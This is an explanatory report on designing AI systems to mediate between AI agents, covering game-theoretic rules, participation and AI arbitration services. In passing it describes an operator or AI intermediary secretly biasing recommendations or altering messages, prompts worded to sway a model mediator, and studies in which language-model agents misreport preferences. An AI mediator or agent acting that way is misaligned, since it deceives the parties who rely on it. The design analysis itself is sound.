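# What an AI system needs to serve as a trusted mediator between AI agents

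## What a mediator does and what agents must trust it with

In game theory, a mediator is a party or program that takes private reports from several agents and recommends an action to each of them. Some mediators also act on behalf of agents that let them. Navigation apps come close to the textbook case. Drivers enter a destination, and the app suggests a route to each, which they are free to ignore. Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2015) use this example in *Robust Mediators in Large Games* and add that a driver may try to mislead the app to get a better route.

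The agents can be AI systems as well as people. Companies now deploy AI agents that buy services and accept terms on their behalf, and two such agents can interfere with each other just as two drivers can. The mediator between them could also be an AI system. The person or organisation that runs the mediator is its operator. It matters to distinguish the two because agents may have good reason to trust a program but no good reason to trust the company whose machine it runs on.

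### The loading-bay game

In game theory, a game is any situation in which several agents each choose an action and each agent's payoff depends on all their choices. For example, two delivery firms, A and B, have trucks that reach the same loading bay at the same time every morning. Each firm's agent chooses Wait or Go without seeing the other's choice. If both choose Wait, the trucks unload in an orderly way and each firm gets 6. If one chooses Go and the other chooses Wait, the firm that chose Go gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both choose Go, they block the bay and each gets 0.

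| Payoffs (A, B) | B Waits | B Goes |
|---|---|---|
| A Waits | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| A Goes | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The usual prediction for such a game is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. The loading bay game has three. In one, A Goes and B Waits, and in another they swap roles. Each of these two favors one firm, and the firms can't tell from the payoffs which to expect.

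In the remaining equilibrium, both agents choose at random. If B Waits with probability *p*, then A gets 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*) by waiting and 7*p* by going. These are equal when *p* = 2/3, so if each agent Waits with probability 2/3, neither can gain by changing its strategy alone. Each firm then averages 14/3, about 4.67, and on one morning in nine both trucks drive in and block each other.

A mediator can do better. Each morning it draws one of the pairs (Wait, Wait), (Go, Wait) and (Wait, Go), with probability 1/3 each, and privately gives each agent its own half. The collision never happens, and each firm averages (6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5. (This is not the best rule for the game. One with more weight on (Wait, Wait) pays slightly more.)

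Neither agent has to comply, so the scheme works only if complying is in each agent's interest. Suppose B complies. If A hears Go, B must have heard Wait, so A gets 7 by going and 6 by waiting. If A hears Wait, two of the three equally likely pairs are possible, so B will Wait or Go with probability 1/2 each. A then gets an average of 4 by waiting and 3.5 by going. A does best to comply in both cases, and the same holds for B if A complies. Following one's recommendation is called *obedience*. A *correlated equilibrium* is a distribution over joint recommendations in which every agent does best to obey its recommendation if the others obey theirs.

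Robert Aumann proposed the concept in 1974. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, worked with these same payoffs, under the game's usual name of chicken, and wrote the general test as a set of inequalities. For each action *j* that the mediator might recommend to an agent, and each alternative *q*, the following must hold:

$$\sum_k (h_{jk} - h_{qk})\,p_{jk} \ge 0$$

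Here *h*<sub>jk</sub> is the agent's payoff from *j* when the other agent plays *k*, and *p*<sub>jk</sub> is the probability that the mediator draws that pair. For an agent that hears Wait and considers going, the sum is (6 − 7)/3 + (2 − 0)/3 = 1/3, which passes. The arithmetic is simple, and a computer can do it for far larger games. But it requires the probabilities, so an agent that does not know the mediator's true rule cannot do the check.

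Advice also works only if the agents are willing to follow it. Aumann's example is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. With his numbers, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0. If a coin toss decided who defects, each player would average 3, more than from mutual cooperation. But the player told to cooperate would defect anyway. In such a game, a mediator needs some further power, such as permission to act for the agents that join.

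### Where reports come in

The loading-bay mediator has so far needed no information from anyone, but real payoffs change from day to day. For example, one truck may be carrying fish that can't be left in the sun, and the driver of another may be about to run out of legal driving hours. An agent's *type* is its private information about its preferences, costs or limits, and its *report* is whatever it tells the mediator about its type, true or false. The *recommendation rule* is the announced function from reports and random draws to recommendations.

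*When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (2026) sets out the standard sequence. The mediator commits to a rule before it knows anything. Each agent learns its type and sends a private report, the mediator draws a set of recommendations according to the rule, and each agent sees only its own recommendation before acting. If no agent can gain by misreporting, disobeying, or both, the result is a communication equilibrium, a concept from Roger Myerson (1982) and Forges's *An approach to communication equilibria* (1986). The revelation principle simplifies the designer's job, because whatever outcome agents could reach through a more elaborate exchange with a mediator, they can also reach under a rule that makes it worthwhile to report truthfully and obey.

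Whether the mediator can check a report makes a large difference. Kearns and colleagues call a mediator *weak* if agents can misstate their types to it, and *strong* if it can verify the type of any agent that joins. A strong loading-bay mediator might read the cargo manifest to confirm that a firm has a load of fish. A weak one has to rely on the firm's report, and if urgent loads go first, firms will soon report every load as urgent. In their model, neither kind can make payments or force an action, and agents may refuse to join either.

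### Five requirements

An agent that relies on a mediator needs it to keep reports confidential, stay committed to its rule and be neutral. The agent also needs a way to verify all this, and a reason to join. The loading bay example gives a rough price for each of these needs.

The first requirement is *confidential reports*, along with confidential recommendations. Suppose A learns what the mediator has told B. On mornings when the mediator tells both to Wait, A now knows that B will wait, so A chooses Go and gets 7 instead of 6. A's average rises to 16/3 and B's falls to 11/3, a full point below what B would average in the random equilibrium without a mediator. B cannot profitably retaliate, because when A goes, B gets 2 by waiting and 0 by going.

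If both agents learn both recommendations, (Wait, Wait) fails because each sees that the other is about to wait and prefers the 7 from going to the 6 from waiting. If both Go instead, the average payoff drops to 3. Once recommendations are public, agents will follow a draw only if it is a Nash equilibrium, and no mixture of this game's Nash equilibria can give both firms more than 14/3. The whole gain from 14/3 to 5 therefore depends on neither firm knowing the other's recommendation. Leaked reports cause a different problem. If a firm admits that its load can wait all day and the mediator leaks this, its rival learns when it is safe to Go. A firm that expects such a leak will not admit it.

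*Commitment to the rule* matters even when the operator means well. The pair (Wait, Wait) gives the agents 12 in total, and each of the other two pairs gives 9, so an operator that cares about the total and can choose afresh each morning will always pick (Wait, Wait). Once the agents work this out, each one told to Wait will be certain that the other will wait, and both will Go. The mediator keeps its influence only because it sometimes issues the pairs with lower totals, so it must be unable to stop issuing them, and the agents must know that.

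Breaches of *neutrality* are harder to detect. An operator could announce the 1/3 rule but secretly replace every (Wait, Wait) with (Go, Wait) as a favour to A. A's payoff would then be 16/3 and B's 11/3, the same as when A could see B's recommendation. B hears Wait on two mornings out of three under either rule, so B's own record of recommendations cannot reveal the bias, however long it grows. B could notice by watching A's truck, which now drives in every time B waits instead of half the time. But that takes many mornings and a view of the bay, so it doesn't help agents that meet only once or cannot see each other's actions.

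Agents therefore need *verifiability*, meaning evidence about the mediator's conduct from a source other than their own dealings with it. The problem arises even when an AI system only passes messages along. *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams* (2026) models workers who report to a firm through an AI intermediary that can change a message without the sender seeing the change. The paper proves that forwarding messages unchanged remains an equilibrium in that model. The proof depends on the intermediary's objective, which is to reduce the firm's losses, and workers who cannot see changes to their messages probably could not tell if that objective had been changed.

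Agents also need a *reason to join*. What an agent gains by joining depends on what would happen without the mediator, which the designer of the rule does not control. Firms stuck in the random equilibrium should join, because they would average 5 instead of 14/3. But if the firms have settled into a habit where A always Goes and B always Waits, A already earns 7 and will refuse any mediator that proposes to share.

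A subtler problem, raised by Kearns and colleagues, is that a mediator can get every calculation right and still give agents a reason to stay out or lie. In the most obvious design, the mediator collects every agent's type, computes an equilibrium of the resulting game and recommends an action to each agent. Following the recommendation is optimal for any agent that has joined and told the truth. But an agent that stays out can cause the mediator to compute an equilibrium of the wrong game, or a different equilibrium of the right one, and may prefer the result. Misreporting its type to a weak mediator can have the same effect.

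### Why use a language model at all

The loading-bay rule fits in a few lines of code, which are far easier to trust than a language model. The first reason to use a model anyway is that it can take the agents' reports as written. A fixed program needs a form with a field for every fact that might matter, but the firm's agent may want to write that the fish will keep until about noon unless the ice runs out, and that the driver would rather lose an hour today than on Friday.

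An AI mediator can also deal with terms that have not been written as code. *ADRP* (Stone, 2026), a draft protocol for disputes between AI agents, rejects the assumption that a valid cryptographic proof of a transaction shows that the parties fulfilled the contract. For example, a signed log may establish that an agent delivered a file at noon, but deciding whether the file was the thorough market analysis that the buyer ordered requires interpretation, and ordinary code is poorly suited to that.

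The drawback of using a language model as the mediator is that no one can read its recommendation rule. Aumann's inequalities need the probability of each pair of recommendations, and those probabilities depend on the model's weights, the prompt, the sampling and the exact wording of the reports. Because the reports are text input to the model, an agent may sway its recommendations with clever wording. The recommendations may also favor one agent's style over another's, even if no one intended this.

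GenLayer is a blockchain network on which AI models judge contracts written in ordinary language. On a conventional blockchain, every node must reproduce exactly the same output, but according to GenLayer's documentation, its validators check only whether two answers are equivalent in meaning. In the sample contract, a validator gives a model the same prompt again and accepts the first result if the yes-or-no decisions match. This check catches a validator that makes up an answer, but it would not catch a bias that all the models share.

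Designers can limit the exposure by having the model do less. It could turn each firm's message into a few numbers, such as the cost of an hour's delay, and leave the draw to a fixed program whose rule anyone can inspect. Agents would then have to trust the model only as a translator. This division of work suits loading bays, but it works poorly for disputes over quality, where most of the decision is interpreting the terms. Proposals for trusted model environments, which would confine a model so that it can be given secrets, assume that for some tasks the model will have to judge for itself.

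### AI arbitrators now in use

The deployed services closest to an AI mediator are arbitrators, which judge a deal after it has gone wrong instead of advising both sides beforehand. The best documented is the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, which both parties must opt into. The AI summarises their submissions, the parties correct the summaries, and the AI then drafts an award, which a human arbitrator revises and issues. The parties do not see the AI's analysis of the key issues or its draft. The service opened in November 2025 for two-party construction cases argued on documents alone (*AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025), and it now also takes commercial cases. The association advertises savings of 20–25% in time and 35–45% in cost. Those figures probably rest on few cases, since the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator*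 (2026) reports that the tool had yet to produce its first award in March 2026. Courts may also set limits. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes a Canadian decision that threw out an award because of excessive reliance on AI.

Services that settle disputes between AI agents tend to do so without a human arbitrator, and most of what is known about them comes from their vendors. The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026), which discloses a client relationship, reports that GenLayer's foundation and 26 companies launched Internet Court in July 2026. It describes Internet Court as an open standard that connects agents' contracts, payments and escrow to rulings by AI validators. Abba Baba advertises rulings on escrowed payments in 30 seconds with no human arbitrator. The payments company Circle plans to combine AI jurors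 with human ones, but EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes* (2026) notes that Circle's chief executive did not describe the system as live. The newest entrant, Resolution.inc (2026), announced a platform for businesses, customers and AI agents on 4 December.

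## Writing the recommendation rule

The designer of a mediator must turn an aim, such as the highest total payoff, into a rule that agents will follow out of self-interest. When everyone knows the payoffs, a computer can do this quickly. The task is harder when agents have private information, because the rule must also give them a reason to report it honestly. If a language model does part of the work, the designer may not know exactly what the rule is.

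### Obedience as a linear program

Let σ(*a*) be the probability that the mediator draws the joint recommendation *a*, which contains one action for each agent. Let *u*<sub>i</sub>(*a*) be agent *i*'s payoff when everyone plays *a*, and let *a*<sub>−i</sub> stand for the other agents' actions. Agents will obey if, for every agent *i*, every action *a*<sub>i</sub> it might hear and every alternative *b*<sub>i</sub>,

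$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \sigma(a_i,a_{-i})\,\big[u_i(a_i,a_{-i}) - u_i(b_i,a_{-i})\big] \ge 0$$

This is Aumann's test, extended to any number of agents. The payoffs are known numbers and the probabilities only multiply them, so every constraint is linear. The designer then gives each outcome a score *W*(*a*) and solves a linear program:

$$\max_{\sigma}\ \sum_a \sigma(a)\,W(a)$$

subject to the obedience constraints, with all probabilities at least zero and summing to one.

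In the loading-bay game, let *p* be the probability of (Wait, Wait), *q* the probability of each one-sided pair, and *r* the probability of (Go, Go). An agent that hears Wait loses 1 by obeying if the other agent waits and gains 2 if the other goes, so it will obey if *p* ≤ 2*q*. Similarly, an agent that hears Go will obey if *q* ≥ 2*r*. The total payoff is 12*p* + 18*q*. Since (Go, Go) adds nothing to this total, the designer sets *r* to 0, which leaves *p* + 2*q* = 1. (Wait, Wait) yields a total of 12 and each one-sided pair yields 9, so the designer raises *p* until it reaches 2*q*. The best rule therefore has *p* = 1/2 and *q* = 1/4, and gives each firm 5.25, compared with 5 under the equal-thirds rule. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) solves the same game and confirms that no correlated equilibrium, symmetric or not, has a total payoff above 10.5.

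Agents may obey a rule that is unfair. If *W* is A's payoff alone, the program returns (Go, Wait) every morning. A gets 7, B gets 2, and B still obeys because going would give it 0. The operator may well have a stake too. *Interacting mechanisms* (Forges, Koessler and Salamanca, 2024) revisits Roger Myerson's general version of the problem, in which a principal chooses the rule that maximises his own expected payoff. The score can also leave out people who never talk to the mediator. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* gives the example of RealPage, whose software combined private data from competing landlords to recommend rents. A rule that maximised the landlords' total payoff would have given no weight to the tenants' interests.

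A designer must also test each recommendation separately. Garrido-Merchán shows that checking only that no fixed action does better on average than always obeying is not enough. Suppose a mediator for rock-paper-scissors always gives both players the same move, chosen at random. No fixed move does better on average than obeying, but a player who hears Rock knows that the other heard Rock too, and switches to Paper. The two tests give the same result in games with two actions per player, so the mistake would never show up in a prototype built on the loading bay example.

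The program grows quickly with the number of agents. If each agent has two actions, there are 1,024 joint recommendations for ten agents and over a billion for thirty. Games with several steps are harder to handle because agents learn things between moves. *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games* (2022) handles these games by including each agent's search for its best deviation in one larger linear program.

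### Leaving a margin

Under the 5.25 rule, an agent told to wait expects the same payoff, 14/3, whether it waits or goes. If the payoff for going alone is actually 7.1 instead of 7, the agent will disobey.

The designer can require obeying to be better than disobeying by at least a margin *m*, which changes the constraint on Wait to 2*q* − *p* ≥ *m*(*p* + *q*). A margin of 0.1 lowers the average payoff to about 5.20. With a margin of 0.5, the best available rule is the equal-thirds rule, which has an average payoff of 5.

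Some evidence suggests that real agents need the margin. In *How Far Can an Agent Push?*, Galat and Rizoiu (2026) tested obedience in GLEE, a competition in which language-based agents play economic games against a shared pool of agents and humans. In each of 20 rounds, a seller could recommend a product whose quality the buyer could not see. Across 7,391 preregistered games, the researchers' sellers always recommended good units and randomly varied how many bad ones they also recommended.

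In some games, the product was good enough on average that a rational buyer would purchase even if the seller recommended everything. In those games, recommending everything raised purchases from 61% of rounds to 81%, about half the increase that theory predicts. Where following the recommendation was irrational, recommending everything lowered purchases by 7 percentage points. Where following it was only just rational, purchases were lower in every later exploratory comparison. Repetition also reduced purchases from sellers that recommended everything, from 78% in the first round to 46% by the sixth, the same rate as for honest sellers.

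These sellers had a stake in the outcome and had not committed to a rule, so a neutral mediator might do better. Even so, a designer should be wary of a rule that works only if agents follow a recommendation when they would do just as well ignoring it.

### Private types and the double deviation

When agents have private types, the rule becomes σ(*a* | *t*), a separate set of probabilities for each combination of reports. An agent of type *t*<sub>i</sub> can now claim to be some other type *s*<sub>i</sub>. It can also apply any plan δ that replaces the action it hears with another. Honest and obedient behaviour must beat every combination of the two:

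$$\mathbb{E}\big[u_i(t_i, a)\mid \text{report } t_i\big] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[u_i(t_i, (\delta(a_i), a_{-i}))\mid \text{report } s_i\big]$$

The expectations are taken over the other agents' types and the mediator's draw, assuming that the others are honest and obedient. With finitely many types and actions, the problem is still a linear program. A strong mediator, which can verify types, needs only the constraints with *s*<sub>i</sub> = *t*<sub>i</sub>, which are the obedience constraints.

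The rule must deter agents from combining a lie with disobedience, as well as from doing either alone. Suppose A is rushed on two mornings in three and calm on the others, and only A knows which. When calm, A gets only 5 by going alone, so it always prefers to wait. When rushed, A gets only 4 if both wait, but still gets 7 by going alone. The other payoffs are unchanged. The mediator tells both firms to Wait if A reports being calm, and tosses a coin to decide which firm goes if A reports being rushed. B faces the same odds as under the equal-thirds rule, so it obeys.

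| What a rushed A does | A's average payoff |
|---|---|
| Reports truthfully and obeys | 4.5 |
| Reports truthfully and does the opposite of what it hears | 2 |
| Claims to be calm and obeys | 4 |
| Claims to be calm, hears Wait and goes | 7 |

Neither lying nor disobeying pays by itself, but the two together pay very well, because a report of calm guarantees that B will wait.

There are at least two ways to repair the rule. The mediator could let a rushed A go first every time, so that A has nothing to gain by lying. The total stays at 10, but B's average falls from 5 to 3.33. Or the mediator could keep the coin toss and send B in on at least 5/14 of the mornings when A reports calm, so that a lying A risks a collision. This treats the firms more equally, but lowers the total to about 9.64.

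In some games, the only rule that satisfies both obedience and honest reporting is one that ignores the reports. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* analyses such a game, in which firms set prices for competing products and know only their own costs. High-cost firms set higher prices, and firms also raise their prices when they expect rivals to charge more. Obedience therefore requires that firms reporting high costs face higher prices from rivals. But low-cost firms gain more from high rival prices, because they earn more on each extra sale, so they would claim to have high costs. Payments that depend on the reports would not solve this problem.

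If the firms' private information is about demand instead, a mediator can help, provided that the lowest possible demand is far enough below the average. Under the rule that achieves this, each firm reports only whether its demand is low or high, and when every report is low, the mediator sometimes reveals this. Reporting low leads a firm's rivals to charge lower prices, but it also gives the firm useful information. So before building a mediator, a designer should check whether any honest rule can improve on having none. With many agents, joint differential privacy can also encourage honesty by limiting how much one report can change what everyone else hears.

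### Dividing the work between a model and code

Agents may want to report in ordinary language, but the linear program needs numbers. A designer can combine the two as follows:

1. A language model reads each agent's message in a separate call and fills in a fixed form, with fields such as the cost of an hour's delay and the latest departure time.
2. The agent checks the form and corrects any errors.
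3. Fixed code rejects missing fields and values outside the allowed range.
4. The code computes the payoffs, solves the program or looks up a stored solution, and draws a recommendation.
5. Each agent receives its own action in a standard message.

If the code's rule satisfies the honesty constraints for every form an agent could submit, clever wording gains the agent nothing, as long as it can't affect how the model reads anyone else's message. The model can only turn the agent's message into one of those forms, and none of them gives it a better result than the true one. Mistakes in translation can still hurt an honest agent, which is why the second step matters.

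A parser can easily mistake an agreement for a failure. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran 30 free-text negotiations with one small model and used a simple parser to detect agreements. The parser marked three negotiations as failures. When they read the transcripts, they found that two of the three were genuine agreements in which the agents had not written "ACCEPT" exactly as the parser expected.

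Albayaydh and Zhao also tested whether structuring agents' messages improves their deals. Protocols such as Google's Agent2Agent specify how AI agents find each other and exchange messages, but do not ensure that the resulting deals are efficient or hard to manipulate. The researchers added bargaining and auction rules to Agent2Agent as required message formats, along with a program that checks each message before delivering it. In the bargaining task, two agents divided two goods that they valued differently. An even split achieved 75% of the best possible total. Both models reached a deal in every structured run. Structure raised the average efficiency of deals from 76% to 84% for the larger model, but barely changed it for the smaller one. Checking the messages made results less variable, especially for the smaller model, but the checker could not detect manipulation in text that fit the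 format.

Alternatively, the operator might write just a prompt telling a model to read both messages and recommend whatever is fairest and most efficient. This is quicker to build, but nobody can read the rule the model applies, and a cleverly worded message can sway the model.

Commitment therefore means different things in the two cases. With code, the operator can publish the whole rule, and an agent can compute every probability before it reports. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies mediators of this sort, where the players know in advance what the mediator will do in every situation. With a prompt, the operator can commit only to a procedure, by fixing the model, the text and the settings. Agents then have to estimate the probabilities by running it many times. If a prompted model followed the equal-thirds rule, an agent would need about 126 draws to put its estimated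 gain from obeying Wait three standard errors above zero. Those draws would cover just one pair of messages, and a slightly different message might produce different probabilities. If the model followed the 5.25 rule, no number of draws would reliably put the estimate that far above zero, because the true gain is zero.

### What to fix in advance

The translation step affects the result even when code makes the final draw, so the operator has to settle both the translation step and the code before any reports arrive.

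| Choice | What to fix | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact weights and sampling settings | An update changes the delay cost that the model reads from the same message |
| Prompt | The full text, including any examples | The operator rewords it to favour one firm's style |
| Inputs allowed | Which messages and documents count, their length and the deadline | One firm sends ten messages and the other sends one |
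| Outputs allowed | Fields, units and ranges | One firm's absurdly high delay cost outweighs everything else |
| Objective | The formula for *W*, including each agent's weight | The operator quietly gives A's payoff more weight |
| Tie-breaking | A fair draw between equally good solutions | The solver always picks the firm listed first |
| Source of randomness | Who supplies the random seed, and when | The operator redraws until it likes the result |

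### Whether language-model agents respond as theory predicts

All these constraints assume that agents recognise their own interests. The simplest test of this assumption is an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. An agent's bid determines whether it wins but not the price it pays, so it does best by bidding its true value, whatever the others bid. Rules with this property are called *strategy-proof*.

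Albayaydh and Zhao ran this auction with three agents that valued an item at 40, 65 and 90, 30 times for each of two models. With Llama 4 Scout, the winning bid was exactly 90 every time. With Llama 3.1 8B, it was 90 only once, and ranged from 75 to 100. The item went to the right agent in all 60 auctions, so an operator that checked only who won would have seen no difference between the models. The errors were harmless because the winner's bids still beat the others, but a bid of 75 would have lost to a rival bidding 80.

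Two models from one family are too few to show how common such errors are, but the result supports the researchers' warning that a company could change how its agents respond to a rule just by switching models.

In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) ran a larger test of the same type of auction, with values from $0 to $49. They chose four older models that still made mistakes: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. All four bid too low, by $0.50 to $5.30 on average. The low bids may come from the models' most common written plan, which was to bid a little below the item's value to keep a profit. That plan makes sense only when winners pay their own bids.

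Two changes to the presentation helped. When the price rose step by step and agents only had to decide whether to stay in, the average shortfall was between $0.10 and $1.20. In the original format, adding a short explanation that the bid decides whether you win, not what you pay, cut the average error from $3.20 to $1.95. The models' bids improved even though their plans almost never repeated this explanation. A mediator's designer should therefore judge an explanation by what agents do after reading it rather than by whether they can repeat it.

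The more capable models (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) made almost no errors under the standard wording, with an average error of $0.03. But when Zhu and colleagues described the winner's payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70. In many of its plans, it had correctly derived the best strategy for a different auction, in which winners pay their own bids. The two GPT-5 models were unaffected. The description that agents read is therefore part of the design, and the operator should test it on the models that will use the mediator.

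The agents' own prompts matter too. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) considers VCG, a family of payment rules that extends the second-price auction to more complex choices. It proves that if a model's preferences change with its prompt, then for any payment scheme, some set of prompts makes truthful reporting strictly worse than another report. The proof assumes the preferences are the model's own. If they belong to a firm and the model only reports them, the usual guarantee that no report does better than a truthful one still applies to the firm, but the firm must make sure its prompt describes its preferences correctly.

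Agents that reason well are more likely to exploit a badly designed rule, so a designer should expect them to notice when lying would benefit them. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) studies rules that assign participants to places according to their stated preferences, as in school admissions. Strategy-proof rules, under which no participant can gain by misreporting preferences, worked even better with language-model agents than with people. But under the Boston mechanism, an admissions rule in which a false ranking can win a participant a better place, the agents misreported extensively.

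## Giving agents a reason to join

Honest reporting and obedience matter only once an agent has joined the mediator. An agent will join if it expects at least as much from joining as from staying out, a condition called a *participation constraint*:

$$\mathbb{E}[u_i \mid i\ \text{joins}] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[u_i \mid i\ \text{stays out}]$$

The right-hand side is the agent's *outside option*. It depends partly on the mediator, because the other agents may have already joined, and the mediator's rule determines what they do when agent *i* does not join.

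### Why a good offer can fail

If the loading-bay firms already let A Go while B Waits every morning, A gets 7 and has no reason to accept the 5.25 that the best even-handed advising rule offers. No other advising rule would give A a reason to join either. No outcome in the game gives A more than 7, and the only rule that gives A 7 recommends (Go, Wait) every morning, which is what the firms already do.

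A payment could solve this. If B paid A 2 every morning under the 5.25 rule, A would average 7.25 and B 3.25, so both would do better than under their old habit. A fixed payment doesn't depend on what the firms do at the bay, so it wouldn't affect whether they obey. But Tewolde and colleagues point out that transfers are often impractical, since what one agent gives up may be worth much less to the agent that receives it.

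### Mediators that act for those who join

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009), in *Strong mediated equilibrium*, studied a mediator that asks agents for the right to play on their behalf. It plays for those that agree, in a way fixed in advance, and the rest play for themselves. This is an *acting mediator*. (The word "strong" in the title has nothing to do with verifying types. It means that no group of agents can gain by deviating together.)

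An acting mediator needs a plan for every group of agents that might join. With ten agents there are 1,023 such groups, so the plan might depend only on how many have joined.

In one prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other agent gets 0. Advice is useless here, as in Aumann's example. An acting mediator can instead cooperate for both agents if both join and defect for a lone joiner.

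| Payoffs (A, B) | B cooperates | B defects | B joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| A joins | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

A always gets more by joining than by cooperating on its own. Compared with defecting, A gets the same by joining if B stays out, and 3 instead of 1 if B joins. Joining is therefore *weakly dominant*, meaning it is never worse than the alternatives and sometimes better. The same is true for B, so both can join and get 3.

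However, both agents staying out is still an equilibrium, because if A expects B to stay out and defect, A gets 1 whether it joins or not. The operator could break this tie by promising a small bonus to an agent that joins alone. Joining would then be strictly better for A whatever B did, and if both joined, the operator would never have to pay the bonus.

Acting also removes the obedience constraints. In the loading-bay game, an acting mediator can play Wait for both firms every morning and give each 6 instead of 5.25. It doesn't need to hide one firm's action from the other, because neither firm can change its move. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz showed in *Routing Mediators* that a natural class of acting mediators can also route traffic fairly and efficiently, with outcomes that remain stable even if groups of agents deviate together.

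### What an agent gives up by delegating

An agent that delegates its move to a mediator cannot take the move back, whereas it could ignore bad advice. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects is sure of a payoff of at least 1. If agents A and B both join, a dishonest mediator could cooperate for A and defect for B, leaving A with 0 and B with 5.

Suppose the mediator does this on a fraction ε of days and otherwise follows its rule. If B has joined, A averages 3(1 − ε) by joining and 1 by staying out. A therefore does better by joining as long as the mediator betrays it on fewer than two days in three. So agents' continued use of a mediator is only weak evidence that it is honest.

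Agents can limit the damage by delegating narrowly. A delivery firm might let the mediator choose between Wait and Go at one bay for one week, but not reschedule the truck or accept charges.

### When a threat becomes coercive

What an acting mediator does for a lone joiner determines what the other agent gets by staying out. Suppose B has joined the loading-bay mediator, A has not, and the mediator offers 6 to each firm if both join. If A knows the rule, its choice depends on how the mediator would play for B alone:

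| Mediator's play for B if A stays out | A's best payoff outside | Does A join for 6? |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 7 | No |
| Wait with probability 2/3 | 4.67 | Yes |
| Go | 2 | Yes |

One reasonable test is that an agent that stays out should be no worse off than if the mediator did not exist. The prisoner's dilemma rule passes, because an agent that stays out and defects against a joiner gets 1, the same as without a mediator. Tewolde and colleagues prove that a general version of this rule can support any outcome that every agent strictly prefers to a chosen equilibrium of the original game. If anyone stays out, the mediator plays the joiners' strategies from that equilibrium.

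Playing Go for B fails the test if A is used to getting 7. It is also risky for B, because if A plays Go anyway, both firms get 0.

The middle row is harder to judge because the game has three equilibria and the firms may disagree about which one would prevail without the mediator. A can call 4.67 a threat because it used to get 7, while B can reply that A got the 7 only out of habit and was never entitled to it. Game theory can't determine which baseline is right, so the operator should publish the one it chose along with the rule. The test also protects agents less if one mediator becomes dominant, because agents outside it may have nobody left to deal with.

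### Partial participation and the right to leave

With three or more agents, some may join while others benefit from their cooperation without joining. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) trained a mediator and a set of agents together by trial and error. Each agent could join or play for itself. In a prisoner's dilemma, agents without a mediator cooperated less than 1% of the time, while agents with one joined about 96% of the time.

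The three-agent game was harder. Each agent could keep one unit or contribute it to a common pool, which was doubled and split equally among all three. A mediator that maximised the joiners' total payoff contributed for them whenever at least two joined. Compared with nobody contributing, each agent would gain 1 if all three joined. If only two joined, each of them would gain 1/3 and the agent outside would gain 4/3, so two agents joined and the third stayed out.

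The solution was to have the mediator contribute less often for a partial group. If it contributes for a pair only 75% of the time, the outsider's expected gain falls to 1, the same as from joining. Ivanov and colleagues added participation constraints to the mediator's training, and it learned to contribute for a pair 77% of the time.

| Agents in the game | Joining rate, mediator maximises joiners' total | Joining rate, participation constraints added |
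|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66% | 92% |
| 10 | 16% | 96% |
| 25 | 12% | 93% |

This rule isn't coercive by the test above, because the outsider in the three-agent game still gains 1. It would gain nothing if there were no mediator and nobody contributed.

A mediator can also drive agents away by asking one of them to accept less so that the total is higher. In another of these games, the total was highest when one agent got 5 and the other got 0, but the second agent could get 1 by defecting. When the mediator only maximised the total, the second agent almost never joined. With the constraints, the mediator gave that agent 0 only about 40% of the time and otherwise had both agents cooperate for 2 each. The second agent then averaged about 1.2 and joined 98% of the time.

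The right to leave protects agents from a bad mediator, but it also limits what a good one can do. Ivanov and colleagues tested this in a two-round game. Under cooperation, the first agent lost 1 and the second gained 4 in the first round, and both gained 2 in the second. Mutual defection gave both agents nothing in either round. When agents could choose each round whether to join, the first agent joined in the first round only 1% of the time. When joining covered both rounds, it joined 99% of the time, because it gained 1 overall.

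Designers can compromise by fixing the times when agents can leave. For example, a delivery firm could be free to leave at the end of any week, but not on a morning when it has lost the draw. Short commitments make more sense while a mediator is new and agents have little evidence about how it behaves.

### Whether language-model agents join

How well a language-model agent can do without the mediator depends on which models it will meet. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared twelve models with people, who cooperate 20% to 50% of the time in studies of the prisoner's dilemma. Each model either cooperated far more often than that or never cooperated. An agent that expects to meet a reliable cooperator can get a payoff of 5 by defecting, so it would prefer that its opponent not know about the mediator.

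Tewolde and colleagues offered acting mediators to six language-model agents from 2024 and 2025, in four games where self-interest undermines cooperation. The researchers told each agent to maximise its own points. The agents proposed mediators, voted on them, and then decided whether to delegate to the winner. In separate runs, the agents did the same with contracts that attached payments to actions. The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

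| Game | Neither | Mediator | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10% | 83% | 84% |
| Public goods, three players | 3% | 47% | 88% |
| Traveller's dilemma (undercutting a rival's price) | 6% | 67% | 71% |
| Trust game (investing with a partner) | 9% | 81% | 78% |

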